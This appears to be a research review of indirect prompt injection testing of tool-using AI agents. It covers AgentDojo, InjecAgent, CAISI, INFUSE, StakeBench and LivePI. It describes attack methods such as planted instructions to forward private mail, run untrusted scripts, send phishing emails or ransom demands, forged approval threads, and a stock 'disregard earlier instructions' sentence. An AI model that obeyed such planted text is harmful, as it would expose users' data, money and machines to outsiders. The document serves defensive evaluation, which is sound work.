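# Adversarial testing of AI agents with realistic injected content and multi-step scenarios

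## How planted instructions take over an agent, and what a test consists of

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The tools let it open a mailbox, run a program, edit a file or fill in a web form. They also bring in text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Anyone who can email the user, for example, can put instructions in front of the agent. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in content the agent reads while working for someone else. The agent is hijacked if it carries out that instruction.

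Adversarial testing means planting such instructions on purpose, in an environment where they can do no damage, and recording what the agent does. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize the morning's inbox. One of the twenty emails, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send the user's private messages to an outside address. A person skimming the inbox would ignore or report it. Whether the agent does the same depends on how the text reaches the model.

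### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text, and the model replies with more tokens. If the reply requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the unchanged prompt and queries the model again. The loop can include hundreds of tool calls and ends when the model replies with a message to the user instead.

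In the inbox example, the model's first pass produces a request to fetch the mail, and the software appends all twenty messages to the model's input. On the second pass, the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's passage as one sequence. If it then outputs a call to the forwarding tool, the software runs that call too, because the basic loop doesn't check whose instructions led to it.

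The prompt does carry labels. Codex gives each message a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) and marks tool output as such. But the labels are part of the same stream as the text they label, and training only makes the model tend to follow them.

Older kinds of software separate instructions from data more firmly. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which tell the database engine which part is the command, so that it never executes the rest. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that current language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C calls the model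 an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that an outsider can persuade it to use. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that language models lack the explicit separation of instructions and data common elsewhere in computing.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity follows the role labels on text. The researchers put identical passages of web text under different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. The researchers then applied the classifier to a short conversation in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, where the style of the text affected the result more than its label did. Text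 in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion on this measure was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) gives each token one of two internal representations, depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. This lowered attack success without any safety training, but the experiments covered only single exchanges, where text can be labeled as instructions or data in advance. Labeling is harder for an agent, because a user may reasonably ask it to follow the steps in a document, which makes the document both data and instructions.

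### Whose instruction it is

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, for attacks in which someone other than the user plants the instructions. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. They planted instructions in web pages that Microsoft's Bing Chat read from a browser sidebar, and in messages to a mock assistant that could read email, send email and consult an address book. In one demonstration, an incoming email led the assistant to look up the user's contacts and send them the planted text, spreading it like a computer worm. The mock tools returned prepared content and touched no real accounts. The demonstrations showed that hijacking is possible but did not estimate how often it happens.

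Two related problems differ from this one. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system's own input box, for example to make a company's chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. In misuse, the user asks the agent for something harmful. AgentHarm, a set of test tasks, measures whether the agent refuses such requests. A good result on it is only weak evidence that an agent will resist instructions planted in an inbox, because forwarding an email is an ordinary action that would be fine if the user had asked for it. It is harmful only because someone else did, so a model that has learned only to recognise harmful requests would not catch it.

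Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, go further and define injection by authority alone. Planted content counts if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine, whether or not it reads like a command. In their example, an agent is settling a refund dispute. The user has told it to take the amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence states that the authorised refund is $1,074.99. The evidence contains no instruction, yet the buyer gains if the agent believes it. Most tests still plant instructions, so a good score on them is little evidence that an agent can resist this kind of tampering.

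### The parts of a test

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats the scenario as the basic unit of a test. A scenario is one combination of an environment, a user task, an injection point and an injection task. A run is one complete execution of the agent on a scenario.

The user task is the legitimate job, here the summary. It has to lead the agent to the planted text, or the test measures nothing. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited an existing benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 planted instructions never reached the environment. The software reported no error and counted those runs as attacks the agent had faced.

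The injection point is the place the attacker is assumed to control, such as the body of one email, but not the user's calendar or the other nineteen messages. In AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated workplaces, the designers put placeholders where untrusted text would naturally appear. The planted text therefore sits inside realistic content rather than at the end of a tool's output, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes.

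The injection task is what the attacker wants the agent to do, in this case to forward private messages. The agent must be capable of this task, which AgentDojo checks by assigning it as an ordinary user request. If the agent cannot forward the messages even when its own user asks, its failure to forward them during an attack is not evidence that it resists injection.

The threat model specifies what the attacker knows, controls and can repeat. The stranger in the example controls one email and cannot alter the user's request, but may or may not know that the user will ask for a summary. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows what sort of decisions the agent makes but not the exact task. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, let attackers read the whole conversation up to the injection point and told them the exact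 tool call to aim for. They acknowledge that real attackers would usually know less, and present their results as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. The two sets of results are not comparable, even if both are called "attack success rate". If the stranger can send a hundred emails, the relevant measure is success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

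The judge decides whether the attack succeeded. For the inbox, this can be a program that searches the outgoing mail for private messages sent to the attacker's address. A simpler program that checked only whether the agent used the forwarding tool would also count it as a successful attack when the agent forwarded a message because the user asked it to. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs both ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when judged by the tool's name alone and 1.2% when judged by what the agent did with the tool.

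Judging some outcomes, such as whether a summary is misleading, requires reading the text, and testers often use a second language model for this. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that text that hijacks the agent may hijack the judge too, so they used fixed program checks on the state of the environment instead. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a program checked for the harmful action and a language model scored whether the agent's closing message revealed the attack. They included the second check because users mostly see only that message. In the inbox example, the user would get a summary of the morning's mail with no hint that the agent had also sent anything out.

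### What the scores count

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the injection task:

attack success rate = attempts in which the agent carries out the injection task ÷ all attack attempts

Every reported success rate needs to state whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If testers make 200 attempts spread over 20 scenarios and ten succeed, each in a different scenario, the attack succeeded in 5% of attempts but in 50% of scenarios.

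Definitions of success also vary. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the human contestants had to get the agent to complete both the user task and the injection task, but the main results counted only the injection task. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack as successful even if the safeguard (a protection outside the model) raises an alarm, as long as the alarm comes after the harm. That seems right, since a late alarm doesn't prevent the harm.

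An agent can also meet the attacker's goal by accident. If the goal is to leave one email out of a summary, a careless agent may leave it out anyway. Testers can measure how often this happens by running the scenario with nothing planted. In *LongPIBench* (2026), one small model met the attacker's goal in an email-summary task 2% of the time without an injection. The rate should be close to zero for a goal like forwarding private mail to a stranger.

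Besides security, Debenedetti and colleagues measure how often the agent completes the user's task with no attack present, and how often it does so under attack without harmful side effects. The gap between these rates includes both runs in which the attack hijacks the agent and runs in which it only keeps the agent from finishing the user's task. Safeguards can also raise false alarms by flagging or blocking legitimate work, as when a filter stops the agent because a colleague's email contains the words "please forward this". Debenedetti and colleagues tried one injection detector that raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful.

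Two imaginary agents, neither with a safeguard, show why all these numbers should be read together. One never does anything, while the other is fully capable and follows every instruction it reads, whoever wrote it.

| Measure | What testers count in the inbox example | Agent that does nothing | Agent that follows every instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attacked runs in which private messages reach the attacker | 0% | 100% |
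| User-task success, no attack | Clean runs that end in a correct summary | 0% | 100% |
| User-task success under attack | Attacked runs with a correct summary and nothing forwarded | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms | Clean runs in which a safeguard raises an alert | 0% | 0% |

The idle agent scores perfectly on two measures, because no attack succeeds against it and it raises no false alarms. Shaw's "balanced accuracy", the mean of the attack failure rate and the success rate on clean tasks, does not distinguish the two agents, since both score 50%.

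Some real agents come close to the idle one. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested phone-operating agents on risky decisions, such as a payment screen that the user had not approved. One agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided the harmful action in 90.5% of cases. That figure combines the 19.0% of cases in which it chose the safe action with the 71.5% in which it did nothing useful, for instance tapping somewhere irrelevant. It might well become harmful as it gets better at using a phone. Shaw met an extreme case in a small coding model that failed to produce a valid tool call on any of ten trivial tasks, and reported its security as "unmeasurable rather than secure".

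Security and usefulness can improve together. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) notes that in ToolEmu, an earlier test with simulated tools, adding safety requirements to a model's prompt raised its scores for both safety and helpfulness. Debenedetti and colleagues found that several defences improved performance on clean tasks, presumably because they emphasised the user's original request. A defence that lowers attack success may make the agent better at recognising planted instructions or just less willing to act, and testers can tell which only from the user-task scores.

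Evidence about hijacking comes from several kinds of work. A fixed attack set, which is a list of attacks written beforehand, shows how models compare on known attacks. Scenarios with many steps show whether an agent that resists at first gives way later, and repeated runs show how much of a score is luck. To learn how far a determined attacker would get, testers need an adaptive attacker, which revises its attacks after seeing how the target responds. This can be a program or a crowd of people competing for prizes. Developers' pre-release reports cover the models and safeguards that customers will use, but the company selling the product usually chooses the tests. Attacks on agents already in use show whether hijacking works outside the laboratory, but they can't give a success rate because nobody knows how many attempts failed.

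## Tests with fixed attacks in simulated workplaces

Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in June 2024, and most later work that tests tool-using agents with a fixed set of attacks builds on it or criticizes it.

### AgentDojo

AgentDojo has four environments. Workspace has an email inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. Slack has team channels, web pages and files. Travel has flights, hotels, restaurants and rental cars, and Banking has an account and its transactions. Each environment is a collection of software objects filled with invented data, which the agent reads and changes through tools. If the agent sends an email, the message stays in the simulated mailbox, where later tool calls can find it.

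The designers wrote 97 user tasks, the longest of which takes 18 tool calls, and 27 injection tasks of one to twenty steps. They paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment. In Banking, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a December bill while the planted text contains an instruction to send the attacker as much money as possible.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs in 2024 | Pairs in version 1.2.1 |
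|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

The last column comes from *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection. Pairing lets testers produce many cases with little writing, but the 629 original cases are not independent of one another because they reuse the same 27 goals.

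Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it. The software uses this list to find placeholders in text the agent should read during the task, and inserts the attack there. After the run, one program checks the agent's answer and the changes to the environment to determine whether the agent completed the user's task. Another checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for instance whether money went to the attacker's account.

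Debenedetti and colleagues first tested ten models, all of which developers have since replaced. Six of them show the range:

| Model | User tasks solved, no attack | User tasks solved under attack | Attack success rate (attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
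| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed at the injection task even when they tried it. Claude 3 Opus was an exception. It solved nearly as many user tasks as GPT-4o, but attacks on it succeeded less than a quarter as often.

In AgentDojo's Slack cases, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time. One Travel injection task never succeeded. It asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did only one of the two, which AgentDojo scores as a failed attack even if the agent leaked the user's data.

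The wording of the planted text mattered more than anything else the designers varied. The main attack poses as a message from the user, asking the model to do another task before the original one. In a comparison of wordings on GPT-4o, it succeeded in 57.7% of attempts (the paper's main results give 47.7% for the same model), while three other wordings succeeded in between 3.7% and 5.7%. A test using only those three would have made GPT-4o look nearly immune. Addressing the user or the model by the wrong name cut the main attack's success rate roughly in half.

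### InjecAgent

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), built a few months before AgentDojo, is a simpler test in which no tool runs. Each case starts as if the agent had just called a tool for the user, such as one that fetches reviews of a dentist. The agent receives a prewritten response in which the attacker's instruction takes the place of a review. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful tool call that the instruction requests. In cases of data theft, GPT-4 makes up the data this call returns, and the attack succeeds only if the agent then sends that data to the attacker.

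The test crosses 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, for 1,054 cases. Thirty of the attacker instructions do direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door, and 32 steal data. A GPT-4 agent that relied on directions in its prompt to call tools carried out the attack in 24% of the cases with a usable response. That rose to 47% when a fixed sentence before the attacker's instruction told the agent to disregard its earlier instructions. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools carried out the attack in only 6.6% of cases without that sentence and 7.1% with it.

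The forceful sentence made attacks less successful against some models. With Claude 2, it lowered the attack success rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, apparently because it made the attack easier to recognise. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) later measured a similar drop with GPT-4o, from 8.3% to 3.8%. By 2026 the test barely distinguished between models. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 50 of the forceful cases on each of twelve models, and ten scored zero.

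Zhan and colleagues had expected something like this, noting that developers could easily filter out a fixed sentence. Prewritten responses also make it impossible to measure whether the agent finishes the user's job, so an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend against using InjecAgent for future security evaluations.

### What CAISI added, and what its average hid

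AgentDojo's original injection tasks left out several of the things a real attacker would most want. For its tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI spent several days fixing bugs in the scenarios and adding three kinds of injection task.

The first was remote code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the user's machine. CAISI gave the agent a command line on a sealed-off Linux machine that stood in for the user's computer, and planted instructions to download and run a program from an untrusted address. For database exfiltration, the agent had to send out user data in bulk, for example every file in the cloud drive. For automated phishing, it had to write a personal email to everyone the user was due to meet, with a link falsely labeled as meeting notes. CAISI often got the agent to carry out all three kinds of attack, and published the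 extended version.

It then looked closely at five injection tasks:

- sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a two-factor login code to an untrusted recipient
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day
- emailing out the five largest files in the user's cloud drive, deleting the originals and the sent message, and sending the user a ransom demand

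The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks. The malicious script had a high success rate and severe consequences. Mass data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it, since a single success would do so much damage.

An average can't show any of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five tasks succeed 95%, 95%, 60%, 30% and 5% of the time. The average is 57% whether the 5% belongs to the harmless email or to the ransom demand. Because each task counts for a fifth of the average, a safeguard that stopped every malicious script could lower it by at most 20 points, and the same limit applies to one that stopped every harmless email.

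A low success rate on a long task like the ransom demand may also be weak evidence of resistance, because the agent can fail at any of many steps. Success rates rise when the attacker can keep trying. In CAISI's tests, the average rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts per attack.

### INFUSE

AgentDojo's agents choose from a small set of purpose-built tools, while coding agents usually have a command line and can do almost anything with it. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents with this kind of access. The agent's only tool runs shell commands inside an isolated container, and the agent uses it to work on 40 tasks such as debugging, deploying software and organising files. The researchers wrote 56 attacks, including stealing login keys, weakening file permissions and installing poisoned packages, and planted them in places such as file contents, configuration files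 and terminal output.

Across 19 models and 26,220 attacked runs without added defences, attacks succeeded at an average rate of 19.6% per model, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so the figure is not evidence of robustness. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs and carried out the attack in 26.3%, so a user might notice little sign of an attack. It often treated the planted instruction as a step that the job required. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of its runs.

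INFUSE is also one of the few studies to check how much attack success rates depend on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple test agent and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. Some of that drop could be chance, because they replayed only combinations that had already succeeded, and an agent may act differently on a second run. Even so, an attack success rate from a simple test agent is a poor estimate of the rate for a product built on the same model.

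### Program and model judges

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks. Of these, 28 use programs to judge agents, seven use language models, and four use both. The other one relies on scoring guides that people wrote for each task.

Grading programs produce consistent results and can't be manipulated by planted text, but they check only what their programmers anticipated. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found an AgentDojo task in which the agent must summarise an article and send it to a colleague. The program required the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right summary and then a second message failed. In other cases, the attack text overwrote something the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, which made the user's task impossible whether or not the agent resisted the attack. After the researchers fixed these faults, GPT-4o's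 success rate on user tasks under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, which shows that the test itself had caused part of the apparent damage from attacks.

A similar fault distorted results more in Agent Security Bench, another fixed set. It counts an attack as successful when the agent uses a tool belonging to the attacker, but the software added that tool to the agent's selection even when the agent had not picked it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

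Program checks also break in tests unrelated to injection. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes tasks in which success means leaving the environment unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 browser problems stopped working because the live websites they relied on had changed.

A language model used as a judge can recognise an outcome that nobody wrote a check for, but planted text can influence both the judge and the agent. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, lists this among the flaws of these benchmarks and attributes it to software that does not carefully separate the agent's output from the judge's instructions.

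Nguyen and colleagues scored the INFUSE runs with both a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, and programs. Average attack success was 19.6% according to the model and 15.4% according to the programs. The two methods disagreed on 10.8% of runs, and in about three quarters of those, only the model counted the attack as successful. The researchers read 50 of the disputed runs. When only the model had counted a success, the agent had typically started on the attacker's goal without producing the result the program checked for. When only the program had, the agent had usually done something innocent that happened to match the program's pattern, such as writing a file it would have written anyway.

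The models' ranking also depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest attack success rate of the 19 according to the model judge, but only the seventh lowest (11.4%) according to the programs.

To see which judge was right, three people labelled 219 of the runs without seeing any verdicts. The single model judge missed 24 of the 60 runs (40%) in which the people agreed the agent had complied. A majority vote of three models from different companies caught about 95%. The sample deliberately included many runs where the models had disagreed, so the single judge probably does better on ordinary runs. But a 40% miss rate on this harder sample is a good reason not to rely on one inexpensive model, and to have people check a sample whenever a model does the judging.

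### Whether benchmarks rank agents alike

In May 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether four benchmarks rank twelve models in the same order. If they did, a buyer could use any one of them to choose the safer model. The benchmarks were AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests from the user, and ODCV-Bench measures whether agents break rules to meet performance targets.

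They measured agreement with Kendall's W. For *m* rankings of *n* models, with *S* the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total, and leaving ties aside:

W = 12*S* ÷ (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For unrelated rankings from *m* benchmarks, it averages 1/*m*, or 0.25 for four. Li and colleagues obtained 0.10, and random rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time. They concluded that the rankings showed no evidence of agreement.

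That conclusion probably rests on a mistake, because the AgentDojo scores look reversed. They give GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an attack success rate of 100%, although the same three models scored 0% on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute this to highly capable agents following every instruction, including planted ones. But in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) also ran GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, with the attack in tool outputs as usual, and no attack succeeded. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's security score. In AgentDojo's original design, the security function checks whether the attacker's goal was met, so subtracting its result from one would give the share of attacks that failed.

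With that column reversed, the published scores give a W of roughly 0.45 to 0.56, depending on how ties are treated. That is moderate agreement, and it depends heavily on one model, Grok 4.20. The calculation excludes Llama 4 Maverick, which did not complete AgentHarm, and Grok 4.20 ranks least safe of the remaining eleven models on all four tests. InjecAgent barely affects the ranking because nearly every model ties at zero. The study therefore shows neither that the benchmarks contradict one another nor that they are interchangeable. Some disagreement would be natural, because AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench do not test injection.

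Sakib and colleagues provide firmer evidence that model rankings are unstable, because they varied only the location of the planted text. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo and put the same text either in a tool's output or in the tool description that the model reads beforehand. The order changed in 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%). GPT-4.1 fell from 54.9% attack success to 6.8% when the text moved into the description, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 8.8% to 74.6%. GPT-5.4 had 0% attack success on tool outputs, but attacks in the description succeeded in 18% to 41% of attempts, depending on the environment. An attacker can plant text in a description by publishing a tool that other people install.

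### What a fixed set is good for

Fixed sets work well for controlled comparisons like that experiment. When the scenarios, attack text and judge stay the same, any change in the score comes from whatever the tester altered or from chance. For the same reason, fixed sets suit regression checks, in which a developer reruns the set after each update to see whether an old weakness has come back. Running all 629 original AgentDojo cases on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024, cheap enough to repeat often.

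The comparison holds only if the set of cases stays the same. Workspace made up 38% of AgentDojo's cases in 2024 and makes up 59% in version 1.2.1. In Sakib and colleagues' tests, attacks on tool outputs succeeded least often in Workspace, at 10.2% on average, compared with 58.2% in Slack. If their average rate for each of the four environments applied to every case in that environment, the overall attack success rate would fall from 32% on the first version to 25% on version 1.2.1 without any change in the agents.

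A high score on a fixed set is good evidence of a problem, because text that anyone can download already works on the agent. A low score shows only that the agent resists those texts in those places. The developer may have trained the model on similar texts, or the attack may have come in by the one route where the model resists attacks well, as with GPT-5.4.

Defences can also look stronger than they are when tested only against fixed attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a filter that rewrites each tool result before the agent reads it, which cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo to zero. But when they tried new deceptive wordings and let a language model revise its attacks against the filter, attacks succeeded in 30% of the Slack cases. CAISI saw a larger jump in an agent with no added defence, from 11% success with the strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks to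 81% with one that red-teamers developed for that model.

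## What makes injected content and test environments realistic

A fixed test shows how an agent handles certain texts in certain places. How far the result applies to real use depends on whether an attacker would plant such texts there. Testers can check whether the attacker could write to the injection point, whether the text fits its surroundings, whether the harmful action resembles the agent's current work, whether the agent's tools and permissions match a real deployment, and whether the model can tell that it is in a test. An unrealistic choice on any of these raises or lowers the attack success rate, and testers can't assume that the errors cancel out.

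### Places the attacker can reach

Some early tests of web agents let the attacker add pop-ups, banners or hidden page elements, which normally requires control of the website. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) criticises this assumption. It tests computer-use agents, which operate a desktop much as a person does, and lets the attacker write only where a website normally accepts text, such as forum comments, chat messages and shared files. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan similarly requires that any malicious person have a reasonable way to reach the injection point. It also requires that the point hold text of any length, which may favour the attacker, since many real fields, such as calendar titles, are short.

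Giving the attacker unrealistic access inflates the attack success rate. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, which tests browsing agents in a working simulated online shop. Like ordinary participants, the attacker can write reviews, set their ratings and edit a seller's product details. These attacks succeeded in 42–69% of runs, depending on the agent. When the researchers let the attacker alter the user's own request, the range rose to 77–92%. The two sets of attacks used different templates, so access may not explain the whole difference.

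Leaving out places that attackers can reach has the opposite effect. For example, a test that plants only text would miss attacks through product images, which sellers also choose. In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues added a false promotion to the picture of one pack of cola, and the share of trials in which the agent chose that pack rose from 10% to 77%. It rose only to 23% when the page also showed a low rating for the pack.

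Even a reachable place may not suit every attack. In INFUSE, the test of agents with a command line, Nguyen and colleagues ran each attack only on tasks that offered a suitable place for it, which left an average of 1,380 of the 2,240 possible combinations per model.

### Text that fits its surroundings

Agents can refuse a crude request but comply with a better-disguised one that does the same damage. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), GPT-4o resisted all ten basic kinds of data-theft attack. The researchers then reworded the attacks without changing what they leaked. One approach presented the leaked data as an integrity signature, a code meant to prove that a message is genuine. Its success rate averaged 52% but ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the exact wording. An attacker who tried three of the wordings at random would succeed at least once 96% of the time.

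To narrow down the cause, the researchers kept one effective template and changed only the name of the data field and the clause that justified it. The attack succeeded in all 10 attempts when the field was called a signature, in 10 of 40 across four other technical names, and in none of 20 when the name suggested login credentials. As in AgentDojo, testing only the weaker wordings would make the agent look safer than it is.

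Small tests often can't detect such effects. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports four studies on the same 20 scenarios, each changing one variable: how late the agent encounters the planted text, the model, the wording, or the number of turns allowed. No comparison between wordings reached the usual threshold of p < 0.05, although one came close at 0.054. With 20 attempts per wording, even 12 successes against 5 would give that p-value on Fisher's exact test, so the result is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

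Fitting injected text to its surroundings by hand is slow. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates the work with DTap-Red, an agent that attacks other agents. DTap-Red starts with a malicious goal and a program that checks whether the target has carried it out. It uses a library of attack techniques and a memory of earlier attempts to plant text, then runs the target. If the attack fails, a second judge examines whether the target never saw the text or saw it and refused. DTap-Red then moves or rewrites the text, for up to ten rounds. One attack forges an email thread in which the user seems to have approved sending out customer data. Another splits the harm across a calendar note and two to-do items, each of which looks innocent by itself.

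When Chen and colleagues gave agents the malicious goals directly, almost all refused. DTap-Red's attacks succeeded on between 17.7% and 55.7% of indirect attack tasks across eight combinations of model and agent software. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had the lowest rate when running GPT-5.5, and Google's agent software had the highest when running Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers kept only attacks that had worked on a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's agent software, which raises these rates. But they didn't revise the attacks for each new target, which lowers them. The rates may also be too high for agents similar to the stand-in. GPT-5.2's rate was 46.7% on OpenAI's software and 35.6% in OpenClaw.

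The ����surroundings of injected text include other elements, such as star ratings. In StakeBench, one malicious review led GPT-5 agents to carry out the attacker's goal in 55.6% of runs when its star rating matched its negative tone, and in 19.4% when the rating contradicted it. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents carried out the goal in 86.1% of runs either way. A real attacker sets both the text and the rating, so a tester who doesn't match them would make GPT-5 look safer than it is.

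Tests can also overstate the risk when the injected content closely fits the user's request. Liao and colleagues wrote their attacks to match each request, so a user who wanted to install a program found a malicious comment about installing it. They present this as a high-risk case. A real attacker has to guess what visitors want, and many will want something else.

### Harm that resembles the job

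Wang and colleagues tested the effect of making the attacker's goal more or less similar to the user's task, which was shopping for a product. The attacker wanted the agent to buy a different product of the same kind, buy something from another category, or do something other than buying.

| Attacker's goal | Attack success, BrowserUse | User's task disrupted, BrowserUse | Attack success, NanoBrowser | User's task disrupted, NanoBrowser |
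|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a similar product | 70.8% | 12.5% | 79.2% | 8.3% |
| Buy from another category | 30.6% | 9.7% | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| Do something other than buying | 5.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 48.6% |

Both agents were most vulnerable when the attacker's goal was close to what the user had requested. Attacks with unrelated goals succeeded less often but were more likely to disrupt the user's task.

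AgentDojo may therefore understate some risks, because it pairs user tasks with attacker goals whether or not they are related. An attacker who can choose a goal that suits the agent's task may succeed more often than the average over all those pairs. Not every attacker can do this, since a thief who wants login codes, for example, can't easily make a request for them look like part of a shopping task. Reporting results separately for related and unrelated goals would help in assessing both kinds of attacker.

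RedTeamCUA shows a related pattern in attempts to steal files. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to leak files in 82% of scenarios when the planted message came through a chat service, compared with 53% on a forum and 50% on a file-sharing site. It succeeded in 27% of the chat scenarios and in none of the others. Liao and colleagues suggest that sending data is more natural and easier in a chat. Agents may also trust a direct message more than a public comment.

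An attack is harder for the user to notice when its result resembles the task they requested, and it may harm someone else. A planted review that steers the agent to one product may leave the user with an acceptable purchase while competing sellers lose a sale. StakeBench therefore records whether an attack targets the user, a seller or the shop. Attacks on users succeeded in about half of runs and disrupted the user's task in only about 19%. Attacks on sellers succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs and disrupted the task in 35% to 39%. Wang and colleagues' definitions assign at least one kind of shop harm to every indirect attack on a user or seller, which explains why they describe harm to the shop as a nearly universal by-product.

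### Real tools and permissions

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw on a real server rather than in a simulation. They connected it to a working Gmail account, three chat services and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, all of which they controlled.

The attacks in LivePI have five malicious goals: emailing out the user's wallet files, switching off the firewall and security updates, downloading and running an untrusted script, forwarding a summary of private mail, and sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. They arrive through seven channels: WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups, email, a local to-do file, a code repository and an online tutorial.

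Zhao and colleagues used twelve families of attack. Ten are text templates, such as a forged record of approvals or a checklist whose last item serves the attacker, and were selected from 77 in pilot runs. The other two are a direct message in a group chat and malicious code inside a software package. Only 169 of the 420 possible combinations of channel, family and goal were feasible. The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded. Its last row is recalculated with equal weight for each of the seven channels.

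| Channel (number of cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three group chats (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
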